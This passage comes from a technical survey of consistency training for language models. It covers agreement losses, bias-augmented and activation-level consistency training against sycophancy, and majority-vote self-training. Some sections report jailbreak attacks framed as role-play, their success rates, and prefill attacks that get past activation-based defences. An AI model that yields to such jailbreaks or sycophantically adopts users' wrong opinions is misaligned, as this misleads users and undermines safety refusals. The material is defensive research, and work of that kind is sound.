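$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)\big] - \lambda\big[\ln P(y) + \ln Q(y)\big],$$

where $y$ is the verified answer and $\lambda$, here 1, sets the weight of the labels. In the example of the two capitals, the label term breaks the tie. The total loss is 2.22 for the Dutch question and 3.57 for the Australian one, and both losses now fall as the right answer becomes more probable.

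With the combined loss, rewording changed the model's answer on 4.4% of 158 test questions, down from 14.6%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions. On 250 questions from a different collection of X-rays, the share of changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. The comparison did not include a model trained on the labels alone, so it is unclear how much the agreement term contributed.

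Trainers without labels can also prevent collapse by continuing the model's original training task alongside the agreement loss, or by penalising drift. The drift penalty is usually the KL divergence between the new model's output and the original model's, multiplied by a small weight. If the original model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.05 for some X-ray and a collapsed model gives it 0.99, the divergence for that question is 2.9 before weighting. The penalty depends only on how far the answer has moved, so it discourages corrections as much as new mistakes.

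### Early experiments

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of an agreement loss on factual questions in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They studied BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word and are far smaller than current systems. Their benchmark, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns that express 38 relations. A model should complete "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ..." with the same television network.

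The models did poorly, with a best agreement rate of 61%, even though they only had to choose from a list of possible answers for each relation. Given three wordings of a sentence about where Adriaan Pauw was born, BERT-large completed one correctly with "Amsterdam" and the others with "Madagascar" and "Luxembourg". It wrongly named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger under all three wordings. Still, agreement was somewhat related to truth. BERT-large's agreement rate was 65% for facts that it got right under at least one wording and 48% for the rest.

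Elazar and colleagues then trained BERT-base with the two-way KL divergence, summed over all pairs of patterns for a fact. They combined it with BERT's original task of guessing hidden words, using sentences built from the same patterns. They trained on only three relations and tested on 25 others. Accuracy below is for one standard pattern per relation, while robust accuracy covers all patterns.

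| Model | Agreement rate | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the relation's most common answer | 100% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| BERT-base before training | 58.2% | 45.6% | 27.3% |
| Trained on hidden words only | 60.9% | 46.9% | 30.9% |
| Trained on agreement only | 80.8% | 16.9% | 9.1% |
| Trained on both | 64.0% | 47.4% | 33.2% |

Training on agreement alone raised the agreement rate by more than 22 points but cut BERT's accuracy by nearly two thirds, leaving it less accurate than a rule that always gives the most common answer. Training on both agreement and guessing hidden words improved every score, though guessing hidden words accounted for much of the gain. Adding the agreement loss to it contributed 3.1 points of agreement, 2.3 of robust accuracy and 0.5 of accuracy. Scores varied widely from one relation to another, but the overall improvements were statistically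 significant. After further training for reading comprehension, however, the more consistent model did no better than the original on reworded questions.

A year later, *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2022) introduced swarm distillation, which trains a model to make consistent predictions when different prompts present the same unlabelled example. The paper used T0, a model trained to carry out new tasks from a written prompt. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, swarm distillation improved the 3-billion-parameter version by about ten percentage points. Tuning the model on the unlabelled test examples worked about as well as tuning it on a much larger training set.

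Training for agreement can therefore improve accuracy without labels, at least where the model's answers already tend to be right. The same paper reports that even the 11-billion-parameter T0 had a median accuracy of only about 40% on ANLI, a harder test of the same skill. The model has fewer right answers there for the training to spread, and the researchers call their results far from satisfactory.

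### Agreement between answers from different documents

More recent work has applied the idea to retrieval-augmented systems, which search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the model's prompt. Rewording a question can change both which passages are found and how the model interprets them. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) measured both effects on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The passages retrieved for two rewordings of a question overlapped by 32.5% on average. Another language model judged Llama-3.1-8B's answers consistent in 77.8% of cases when each rewording had its own retrieved passages, and in 88.5% when all rewordings shared the same passages.

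The training method uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward:

1. A larger model writes six rewordings of each question.
2. For each rewording, the system retrieves passages from Wikipedia and the model samples four answers.
3. Each answer earns a reward equal to its average similarity to answers to the other rewordings, which is mostly a matter of shared words.
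4. Training raises the probability of answers that earn more than the average for their rewording.

This reward can keep changing the model after a divergence loss would stop. If the model gives "Amsterdam" a probability of 0.6 and one other city 0.4 under both wordings, the KL divergence is zero and training on it stops. But two sampled answers match only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), so the reward can still rise. It is highest when the model always names the same city, whichever city that is.

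The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B on TriviaQA with this reward, with a reward for matching the verified answer, and with both. In the table, exact match requires the whole output to equal the verified answer, while the looser score only requires the answer to appear in the output.

| Reward | Exact match | Contains the right answer | Judged consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 58.0% | 73.0% |
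| Agreement only | 51.5% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Correctness only | 54.0% | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 68.0% | 81.8% |

Training on agreement alone did not make the model collapse, and exact match rose by 9.5 points. The paper offers two explanations. One is that training for agreement across rewordings acts as regularisation, discouraging the model from relying on accidental features of its training data. To earn the reward, the model has to respond to what the rewordings share, much as an image classifier learns to ignore cropping when it sees the same picture cropped in several ways. The other is that correct answers are easier to reproduce than invented ones, which are unlikely to recur across different phrasings and documents. Rewarding agreement therefore favours answers that the evidence supports.

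The gain in knowledge was probably much smaller than the 9.5-point gain in exact match, because the share of outputs that contained the right answer rose by only one point. Most of the improvement in exact match seems to come from tidier outputs, such as "Amsterdam" in place of "The capital is Amsterdam", which a reward for shared words would encourage. The paper gives no error bars, so the one-point change may be noise. Combining the agreement and correctness rewards did much better, with 68.0% of outputs containing the right answer, compared with 60.4% for correctness alone. This fits Qiang and colleagues' results, where an agreement term did little by itself but helped when added to labels.

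The second explanation is somewhat plausible for retrieval-augmented systems. When rewordings of a question retrieve different Wikipedia passages, the answers rest on partly separate evidence, so their agreement is stronger evidence that they are correct than agreement between repeated guesses. The documents then supply the correct information to the training. A model answering from memory has no such source, and it will tend to repeat a misconception from its training text however the question is worded.

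The TriviaQA run also made some use of labels. The larger model saw the verified answer while writing the rewordings, because without it some rewordings changed the question. For instance, "What nationality was Person X?" became "What was the ethnic background of Person X?" The researchers saw no case where the answer leaked into a rewording, but the verified answers did ensure that the rewordings asked the same question.

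The tests on longer, open-ended answers used no verified answers, and the researchers added a small drift penalty to stop the model from settling on answers that agreed but were trivial. A language model judged accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 74% to 78% on ELI5, a set of questions that ask for simple explanations. On Natural Questions, its accuracy fell from 61% to 59%, while its share of consistent answers rose from 53% to 59%. Qwen-2.5-3B improved much more on ELI5, from 38% to 58%. But it also reached 52% without consistency training when the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, from 0 to 0.5. Much of the 20-point gain may therefore have little to do with consistency.

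Consistency also carried over to new data more readily than accuracy did. Llama trained on Natural Questions was more consistent on ELI5 than the original model (69.5% versus 62.8%) but no more accurate. Llama trained on ELI5 was more consistent on Natural Questions (56.8% versus 53.2%) but slightly less accurate (57% versus 61%). The researchers advise choosing the weight of the drift penalty by measuring accuracy on held-out questions, because the agreement reward keeps rising as the penalty weakens.

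### Consistent models that know little

Agreement is not a reliable sign of knowledge, because more consistent models are not always more accurate. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each with five rewordings. They compared each model's accuracy with how often it chose the same option for all six versions of a question. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the two rose together, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, so the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. Plotted against accuracy, consistency forms a U, with high values for both the least and the most accurate models.

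Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they barely understand the question, but add that this doesn't explain why the models that repeat their answers most are also the most often wrong. Two BLOOM models, a Falcon model and a EuroLLM model have identical scores on each of the six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%. The reason may be that all four pick the same option number every time, and so are right only when the correct answer is in that position. If so, these models reached the constant solution without any consistency training.

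Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, make the relation between the two scores precise. Their measure of consistency, $P_C$, is the probability that a model is either right on both or wrong on both of two phrasings of the same problem. If $\theta$ is the share of a problem's phrasings that the model gets right, then

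$$P_C = \mathbb{E}\big[\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2\big],$$

averaged over all problems. A model with overall accuracy $A$ cannot have a $P_C$ below $1 - 2A(1-A)$. At 50% accuracy the minimum is 0.50, at 80% it is 0.68 and at 95% it is about 0.91. High accuracy therefore forces a model to be consistent, but a consistency of 1 is possible at any accuracy. This is one reason why accuracy and consistency rise together in strong models, and it gives no ground for expecting that training for consistency would make a weak model accurate.

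To apply the measure, Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written rewordings of 1,000 reasoning problems. In one type of problem, the model reads the beginning and end of a short story and picks the more plausible of two middle sentences. Two simple models were 100% consistent but only about 52% accurate, which is close to chance. One looks only at which words and short phrases occur, and the other is a small neural network that starts with ready-made numerical representations of words. A model that always chose the same option would score about the same. RoBERTa, a language model that had learned from a large body of text before its training on the task, was 81.5% accurate and 86.3% consistent.

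Language models with broad training can also be consistent when their accuracy is near chance. In the other type of problem, the model judges whether new information makes a conclusion more or less likely. On the three sets of these problems, RoBERTa was 87% to 92% consistent and 78% to 88% accurate. GPT-3 Curie, an early OpenAI model given a few examples in its prompt, was 88% to 91% consistent but only 51% to 53% accurate.

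## What does training a model to copy its answer to a plain prompt achieve?

An agreement loss treats two conflicting answers alike, and training usually favors the one the model is more confident in. Training can work better when there is a reason to trust the answer to one prompt more. Language models tend to adopt the opinions users express, which researchers call sycophancy. When adding a user's opinion to a prompt changes the model's answer, its answer to the plain prompt is probably better, so several methods keep that answer fixed and train the model to give it when the opinion is included too.

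### Copying the answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). It has four steps:

1. Give the model a question without any cue and sample a response, with or without written reasoning.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as a user's remark that a certain option is correct.
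3. Fine-tune the model to give the response from step 1 to the prompt from step 2.
4. Mix in ordinary instructions with the model's own responses to them, to preserve its general skills.

Chua and colleagues picked the option named in the cue at random, so it was sometimes the right one. If the cue had always named a wrong option, the model could have learned to reject whatever the user suggested.

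The loss is the cross-entropy used in paraphrase augmentation, with the model's own response in place of a verified answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_\theta\big(y_t \mid x_{\text{cued}},\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}).$$

The model samples the response $y$ using its parameters before training, $\theta_0$. The response has $n$ tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

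Suppose a model gives "Amsterdam" a probability of 0.9 under the clean prompt and 0.3 under the cued one, with the rest on "The Hague". About nine in ten sampled targets will then be "Amsterdam", and the average loss is $-0.9\ln q - 0.1\ln(1-q)$, where $q$ is the cued probability. The loss falls from 1.119 at $q = 0.3$ to its minimum of 0.325 at $q = 0.9$, so training moves the cued probability all the way to the clean one. With the symmetric KL divergence, the two would have met at about 0.7. At the minimum, the model still answers "The Hague" one time in ten, because training copies its uncertainty along with its preferred answer.

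In the Australian example, agreement training turned probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1 for Canberra into two wrong answers. BCT makes both answers right if the probability on the plain prompt is 0.7, and both wrong if it is 0.1.

The responses in step 1 should come from the model that is about to be trained. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses that an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had written to the clean prompts. Gemini's accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. With fresh responses from Gemini itself, it was 89.1%. The damage seems to depend on how far behind the older model is. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, training on responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash left MMLU accuracy at 84.9%, compared with 85.4% for fresh ones.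 Older responses may also follow guidelines that the developer has since changed.

### Results on GPT-3.5

Chua and colleagues applied BCT to GPT-3.5 Turbo with one type of cue, in which the user suggests an answer. They worded the cue in dozens of ways and placed it at different points in the prompt. They tested the model on new question sets with this cue and eight others. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy of the model on its own responses to clean prompts.

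For most cues, the table shows how many percentage points more often the model chose a wrong option when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
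| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and that of the untrained cues by 37% on average. The control reduced them by 28% and 12%, so part of the benefit comes from fine-tuning a model on its own answers, without any cue. Varying the cue's wording also helped. When Chua and colleagues used a single version of the cue, the effect of the untrained cues fell by only 20% on average.

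BCT only works if there is a prompt without the distracting feature to copy from. When that feature is the order of the options, no such prompt exists, because a list always has some order.

The training had modest downsides. The model's score for following instructions rose from 8.35 to 8.41 out of 10, but fell to 8.25 when Chua and colleagues left out the ordinary instructions. On tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes, such as copying a text with an error in it, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%.

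### Matching the model's activations

BCT trains the model's output. Irpan and colleagues also tried to make the model process the two prompts alike internally. A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The values of these numbers after a given layer are the activations at that layer.

They first ran a test without any training. While Gemma 2 2B processed a cued prompt, they overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer gave 65%. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model to produce similar activations by itself, with the loss

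$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x_{\text{cued}}) - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(x_{\text{clean}})\big)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $h_{t,\ell}$ is the residual stream at token $t$ after layer $\ell$, and the loss averages the squared distance over tokens and layers. The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, treats the clean activations as constants, so training can lower the loss only by changing how the model processes the cued prompt. Without the stop-gradient, training could also lower the loss by making the model process plain questions as if they carried a cue.

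The two prompts have different lengths, so the loss covers only the run of identical tokens at their end. ACT uses no responses, whether the model's own or verified ones.

Irpan and colleagues trained five models on questions where the user prefers a wrong option and tested them on MMLU. Each cell shows how often the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, then its accuracy on clean prompts. The margin of error is about one percentage point.

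| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 61.7% / 61.6% | 64.0% / 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 80.0% / 78.7% | 82.4% / 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 74.0% / 66.0% | 73.3% / 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 79.5% / 82.3% | 80.1% / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 89.2% / 89.1% | 86.7% / 87.8% |

Both methods improved the four Gemma models' scores by 10 to 15 points. Gemini already followed wrong suggestions much less often, and ACT lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points for no clear gain. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the model to prefer its clean response to its cued one. It worked best on the smallest model (72.0%) but made Gemini worse than before (73.0%).

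The first figure can be misleading because a model also avoids the user's suggestion when it chooses a different wrong option. Every suggestion in training and testing was wrong, so a model that had only learned to reject suggestions would also score well.

Irpan and colleagues applied the same methods to jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in a story or role-play so that the model complies. Here the clean response to copy is a refusal. BCT cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also refused more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. With ACT, it answered 95.2% of these requests, but 52.2% of the attacks still succeeded.

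### Matching MLP activations and attention

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's numbers separately. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) developed a consistency loss for each part.

MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the activations inside the MLP, $m_{t,\ell}$, under the two prompts:

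$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLPCT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\left[1 - \frac{m_{t,\ell}^{\text{cued}} \cdot m_{t,\ell}^{\text{clean}}}{\|m_{t,\ell}^{\text{cued}}\|\,\|m_{t,\ell}^{\text{clean}}\|}\right].$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, so the loss depends on their direction but not their size. For the lists (3, 4) and (6, 8), the loss is zero, while ACT's squared distance would be 25. Gautam and colleagues froze the MLP's weights and trained only the attention weights, so training can lower the loss only by changing what attention passes to the MLP.

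Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares the attention weights. Each layer has several attention heads, and for every token a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. If $A_{t,\ell,k}$ is that distribution for head $k$, the loss is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AttCT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell,k}\Big[D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(A_{t,\ell,k}^{\text{clean}},\, A_{t,\ell,k}^{\text{cued}}\big)\Big].$$

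An attention head that puts half its weight on a user's suggestion of "The Hague" when processing the question will raise this loss, because the clean prompt contains no such suggestion.

Gautam and colleagues tested these methods against sycophancy on five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. On held-out data, AttCT cut the effect of cues by 98% on average and MLPCT by 81%, and both did much better than BCT. ACT did best on a second test, with a cut of 97%. The researchers report almost no change in general ability. But none of the methods worked on another standard sycophancy benchmark. Training a model with MLPCT not to take on a persona from biographical facts in the prompt also left it less able to use such facts in harmless cases.

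They also tested whether training Gemma 3 27B against one problem helps with others. BCT on jailbreaks alone cut the effect of sycophancy cues by 58%. But jailbreaks in the test set still succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 49% before training, so it is doubtful that the model had learned a general resistance to misleading context. Fine-tuning on its own responses may explain some of the drop in sycophancy, as it did in Chua and colleagues' control. MLPCT on sycophancy made the model express more frustration when users repeatedly rejected its answers.

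The methods that match activations also need the distracting text to come before the tokens they compare. Some attacks write the start of the model's response. Gautam, Shah and colleagues explain in a summary of the work that all the earlier tokens then have the same activations with or without the attack, which leaves nothing to train on. Only BCT worked against these attacks.

### The methods on the same data

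These studies used different models, cues and measures, so their figures are hard to compare. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, ran BCT, ACT and AttCT on the same 1,213 questions, with a user's suggestion at the start of each prompt. They added rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), which uses reinforcement learning. The model answers each question many times with and without the cue, and each cued answer earns the reward

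$$r = -(\hat p - p_{\text{ref}})(y - \hat p),$$

where $\hat p$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the shares of answers that name the cued option with and without the cue, and $y$ is 1 if this answer names it and 0 otherwise. If the shares are 60% and 20%, an answer that follows the cue earns −0.16 and any other answer earns 0.24. When the shares are equal, every reward is zero.

The table covers two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first figure in each cell is how often the trained cue made the model switch from a correct answer to the cued wrong one. The second is the same rate for five untrained types of cue, and the third is accuracy on clean prompts.

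| Training | Gemma: trained / untrained / accuracy | Llama: trained / untrained / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% / 55% / 45% | 56% / 42% / 55% |
| BCT | 12% / 42% / 41% | 35% / 42% / 53% |
| ACT | 24% / 48% / 47% | 24% / 33% / 55% |
| AttCT | 26% / 49% / 44% | 27% / 35% / 54% |
| RMCT | 9% / 28% / 46% | 4% / 19% / 59% |

All four methods made the trained cue less effective, but BCT did not make Llama any more resistant to untrained cues. RMCT did best, though after RMCT training Gemma answered D to 54% of clean questions, and a model biased towards one letter will resist most cues that name another. All four methods also weakened cues that named the right answer.

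How well the training worked depended heavily on the cue's position in the prompt. When Gupta and colleagues put the cue at the start, as in training, ACT and AttCT removed more than 90% of its effect on both models. When they put it at the end, the same training removed less than 10%, and BCT made Llama follow the cue more than it had before training. BCT with cues in varied positions worked for cues at the end, but on Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the start. Chua and colleagues had varied the position from the outset, used about eight times as many examples and included written reasoning in half of them, which may be why their training carried over better to new cues.

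Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether the methods have the same effect inside the model. Irpan and colleagues found that BCT moved the activations for clean and cued prompts further apart, and Gautam and colleagues found that ACT, MLPCT and AttCT produce similar internal changes while BCT produces a different one. Gupta and colleagues studied a few attention heads that carry cues to the answer. After training with any of the four methods, resetting those heads to their clean-prompt values corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. They conclude that training reduces the influence of these heads but leaves the mechanism in place. These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. If Gupta and colleagues are right, a stronger or differently placed cue could still change the model's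 answer.

### What perfect copying would give

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under plain prompts and 55 when the user suggests a wrong answer. Between 35 and 55 questions must be right under both prompts, so suppose it is 50. If the model copies perfectly, its answer to the prompt with the suggestion always matches its original answer to the plain prompt.

| Result | Before training | After perfect copying |
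|---|---|---|
| Right under both prompts | 50 | 80 |
| Right only under the clean prompt | 30 | 0 |
| Right only under the cued prompt | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong under both prompts | 15 | 20 |

Cued accuracy rises from 55% to 80%, and robust accuracy over the two prompts rises from 50% to 80%. Neither can go higher, because the model now repeats its 20 wrong clean answers when cued. It used to get five of those questions right with the cue, perhaps because the user's remark made it reconsider.

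GPT-3.5 came close to this limit. Before BCT, its accuracy was 61.7% on clean prompts and 48.0% when a user suggested a wrong answer. After BCT, these figures were 59.4% and 59.0%, so the gap had almost closed. The fall in clean accuracy is within the margin of error.

The limit applies only to copying. Fine-tuning may also change the model's answers to clean prompts, and Gemma 3 27B's clean accuracy rose by about two points after ACT. Irpan and colleagues suggest that the training may have focused the model on relevant facts or prepared it for multiple-choice questions. But there is no reason to expect such gains from the loss, and Gemini's accuracy fell.

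On 30 questions, the model was right only under the clean prompt. Whether it answered them correctly depended on whether the user happened to mention a wrong opinion. Users often do, so the situations in which it answers wrongly are close, and its right answers were unsafe. Perfect copying removes this luck. The model then says "Amsterdam" whether or not the user seems to want "The Hague", and its 80 right answers are safe relative to the two prompts.

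The 20 wrong answers become just as stable. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, only 45% of the clean answers used as BCT targets were correct for Gemma, and 53% for Llama. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume the model behaves well on clean prompts, and could make it consistently unsafe if it doesn't. For jailbreaks, they kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly. A similar filter for factual questions would keep only those the model answers correctly, which requires verified answers. The assumption fails more seriously for models that someone has deliberately trained to misbehave.

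A model's correct answer to a plain prompt may still depend on how the question is worded. Chua and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 ten paraphrases of each question and measured the spread of its answers by their entropy, which is zero if all the answers are the same and one bit if they split evenly between two. The entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 both after BCT and for the control. Training the model to resist users' opinions had not made it more consistent across paraphrases.

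## When does training on a model's own majority answers lead to the truth?

BCT copies the answer a model gives to a plain prompt, and that answer may be a fluke of sampling or of the prompt's wording. A trainer can guard against flukes by collecting many answers to a question and training on the most frequent one:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt, or ask the question in several wordings.
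2. Count the answers and take the majority answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Fine-tune the model on the pseudo-label, or use reinforcement learning to reward answers that match it.
4. If desired, start again with the updated model, whose votes may have changed.

Training a model on its own majority answers, like training it with an agreement loss, doesn't require verified answers. The answer it learns is true if its most frequent answer is true, and on some questions it isn't.

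### From voting to training

Majority voting was first used to answer questions, without training. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) sampled many written chains of reasoning for each question and chose the answer that most of them reached. On GSM8K, taking the majority answer from 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 43.0% to 69.2%. Agreement among the samples also correlated strongly with accuracy, so low agreement suggested that the model did not know the answer.

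Sampling 40 answers takes 40 times as much compute as sampling one, so *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) uses the majority vote in training instead. The method samples several lines of reasoning for each question, takes the majority answer, and keeps every line of reasoning that leads to it, including any with faulty steps. It then writes these out in several prompt and answer formats and fine-tunes the model on them. According to *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025), this improved performance on GSM8K by up to 7.7%. That paper then applied the idea to different wordings of the same prompt.

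### Letting wordings vote

Hejabi and colleagues worked with classification tasks, in which the model chooses from a fixed list of answers. Each question came in 4 to 15 wordings, and the model's most probable answer under each wording counted as one vote. An answer that won more than half the votes became the pseudo-label. If no answer did, they left the question out of training.

The main loss, consensus cross-entropy, is the paraphrase augmentation loss with the majority answer $c^*$ in place of the verified one:

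$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCE}} = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \ln p_\theta(c^* \mid x_v),$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_V$ are the wordings. A second, alignment term compares the wordings with each other. It picks a confident group $T$, consisting of the wordings that favour the majority answer by the widest margins, and leaves the others in a group $S$. The term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{JS}}(T) + \frac{w}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_s \,\|\, \bar q_T\big).$$

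The first part brings the confident wordings closer together. The second moves each remaining wording's distribution $q_s$ towards the confident group's average, $\bar q_T$. The weight $w$ grows with the gap between the two groups. When all wordings give the same answer confidently, only the first part applies.

Suppose a model gives "Amsterdam" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 under five wordings, and gives the rest to "The Hague". Amsterdam wins the vote three to two. The consensus cross-entropy is 1.12, and 83% of it comes from the last two wordings. If the confident group contains two wordings, the alignment term pulls the other three towards that group's average of 0.8. Swarm distillation would do worse here. Hejabi and colleagues prove that it pulls every wording towards the average of all five, 0.48, so the model would end up answering "The Hague". Voting can also do worse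 than averaging. If three wordings gave Amsterdam 0.4 and two gave it 0.95, the average would be 0.62, but The Hague would win the vote.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 11 datasets. They measured performance with F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most cases of a label and rarely applies it wrongly. The table gives average changes in points, and the last column is the standard deviation of F1 across wordings.

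| Training | Agreement rate | Mean F1 | Spread across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.38 | +1.40 | −0.47 |
| Consensus cross-entropy only | +11.68 | +8.36 | −3.05 |
| Flip-Flop Consistency (both terms) | +11.62 | +8.94 | −3.29 |

The majority labels account for nearly all of the gain, and the alignment term adds about half a point of F1. Results on Llama 3.2 3B were similar, with agreement up 14.2 points and mean F1 up 8.0.

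The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. Hejabi and colleagues also scored the original model's majority labels against the verified ones, which shows how accurate the training signal was at the start. Results for seven of the 11 datasets are below.

| Dataset | F1 of majority labels | Mean F1 | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 92.8 | 81.7 → 90.8 | 81.5% → 90.7% |
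| StoryCloze (story endings) | 89.2 | 85.4 → 96.3 | 85.2% → 97.3% |
| RTE (implication) | 83.1 | 77.9 → 81.6 | 85.1% → 93.4% |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 38.7 | 42.4 → 41.7 | 74.3% → 75.2% |
| HellaSwag (next sentence) | 37.8 | 35.4 → 70.3 | 50.9% → 77.0% |
| CB (implication) | 35.8 | 31.7 → 31.8 | 46.7% → 50.3% |
| WiC (word meanings) | 1.2 | 11.5 → 10.0 | 85.0% → 87.0% |

Where the majority labels were good, training improved both agreement and F1. On WSC, CB and WiC the labels were poor, and the model became slightly more consistent without becoming more accurate. WiC asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A majority existed for 99.6% of its questions, but the majority labels had an F1 of 1.2. The model was probably answering "no" to almost everything, which gives high agreement and an F1 near zero.

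HellaSwag doesn't fit this pattern. Its majority labels were about as bad as those for WSC, but the model's score doubled. Copying the original majority answers could not have produced that gain, so the model must have learned something those answers did not contain.

The method also carried over to other data. Hejabi and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another for 80 pairs, and mean F1 rose in 74 pairs and agreement in 64. They left out CB, WSC and WiC as training sets because the method had failed there, so the average overstates how well the method transfers. When they trained on 5 or 10 wordings of a dataset and tested on others, more training wordings generally gave better results on the unseen wordings.

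The training used no verified answers, but the experiment did. The researchers chose settings for each dataset by hand and kept the version of the model with the best F1 on labelled validation data. Someone without labels could not do this and would have had no warning about WiC.

### Rewarding the majority answer

*TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions it will be tested on, without their answers. The model samples many answers to each question, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. The updated model then samples new answers, so the majority answer can change during training.

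According to *TTRL*, a model trained this way can do better than the majority vote that supplied its rewards. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite its result that training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 64 samples from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500. The trained model's single answers were also more accurate on average than the original 66.4% majority vote.

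Wilson and colleagues also compared published results for several methods of this kind with training on verified answers. TTRL recovered about 110% of the gain from verified answers, but this overstates its success because it trained on the test questions and the comparison model did not. Other methods that take a majority vote from the current model recovered between 55% and 100%.

These results are surprising if we consider each question separately. A majority vote only selects the answer the model already gives most often, so if that answer is wrong, rewarding it should make the model more likely to repeat the error.

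### Two ways for a majority to be wrong

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) analyses this separately for each question. It assumes that each question has two possible answers and that the majority is taken over an odd number $m$ of independent samples. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a single sample is right. The population majority is the answer that would win with unlimited samples, so it is right if $\rho > 1/2$ and wrong if $\rho < 1/2$.

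A pseudo-label can then be wrong for two reasons. Let $B$ be 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the probability that the sampled majority differs from the population majority. The probability $U$ that the pseudo-label is wrong is

$$U = (1-B)\,V + B\,(1-V).$$

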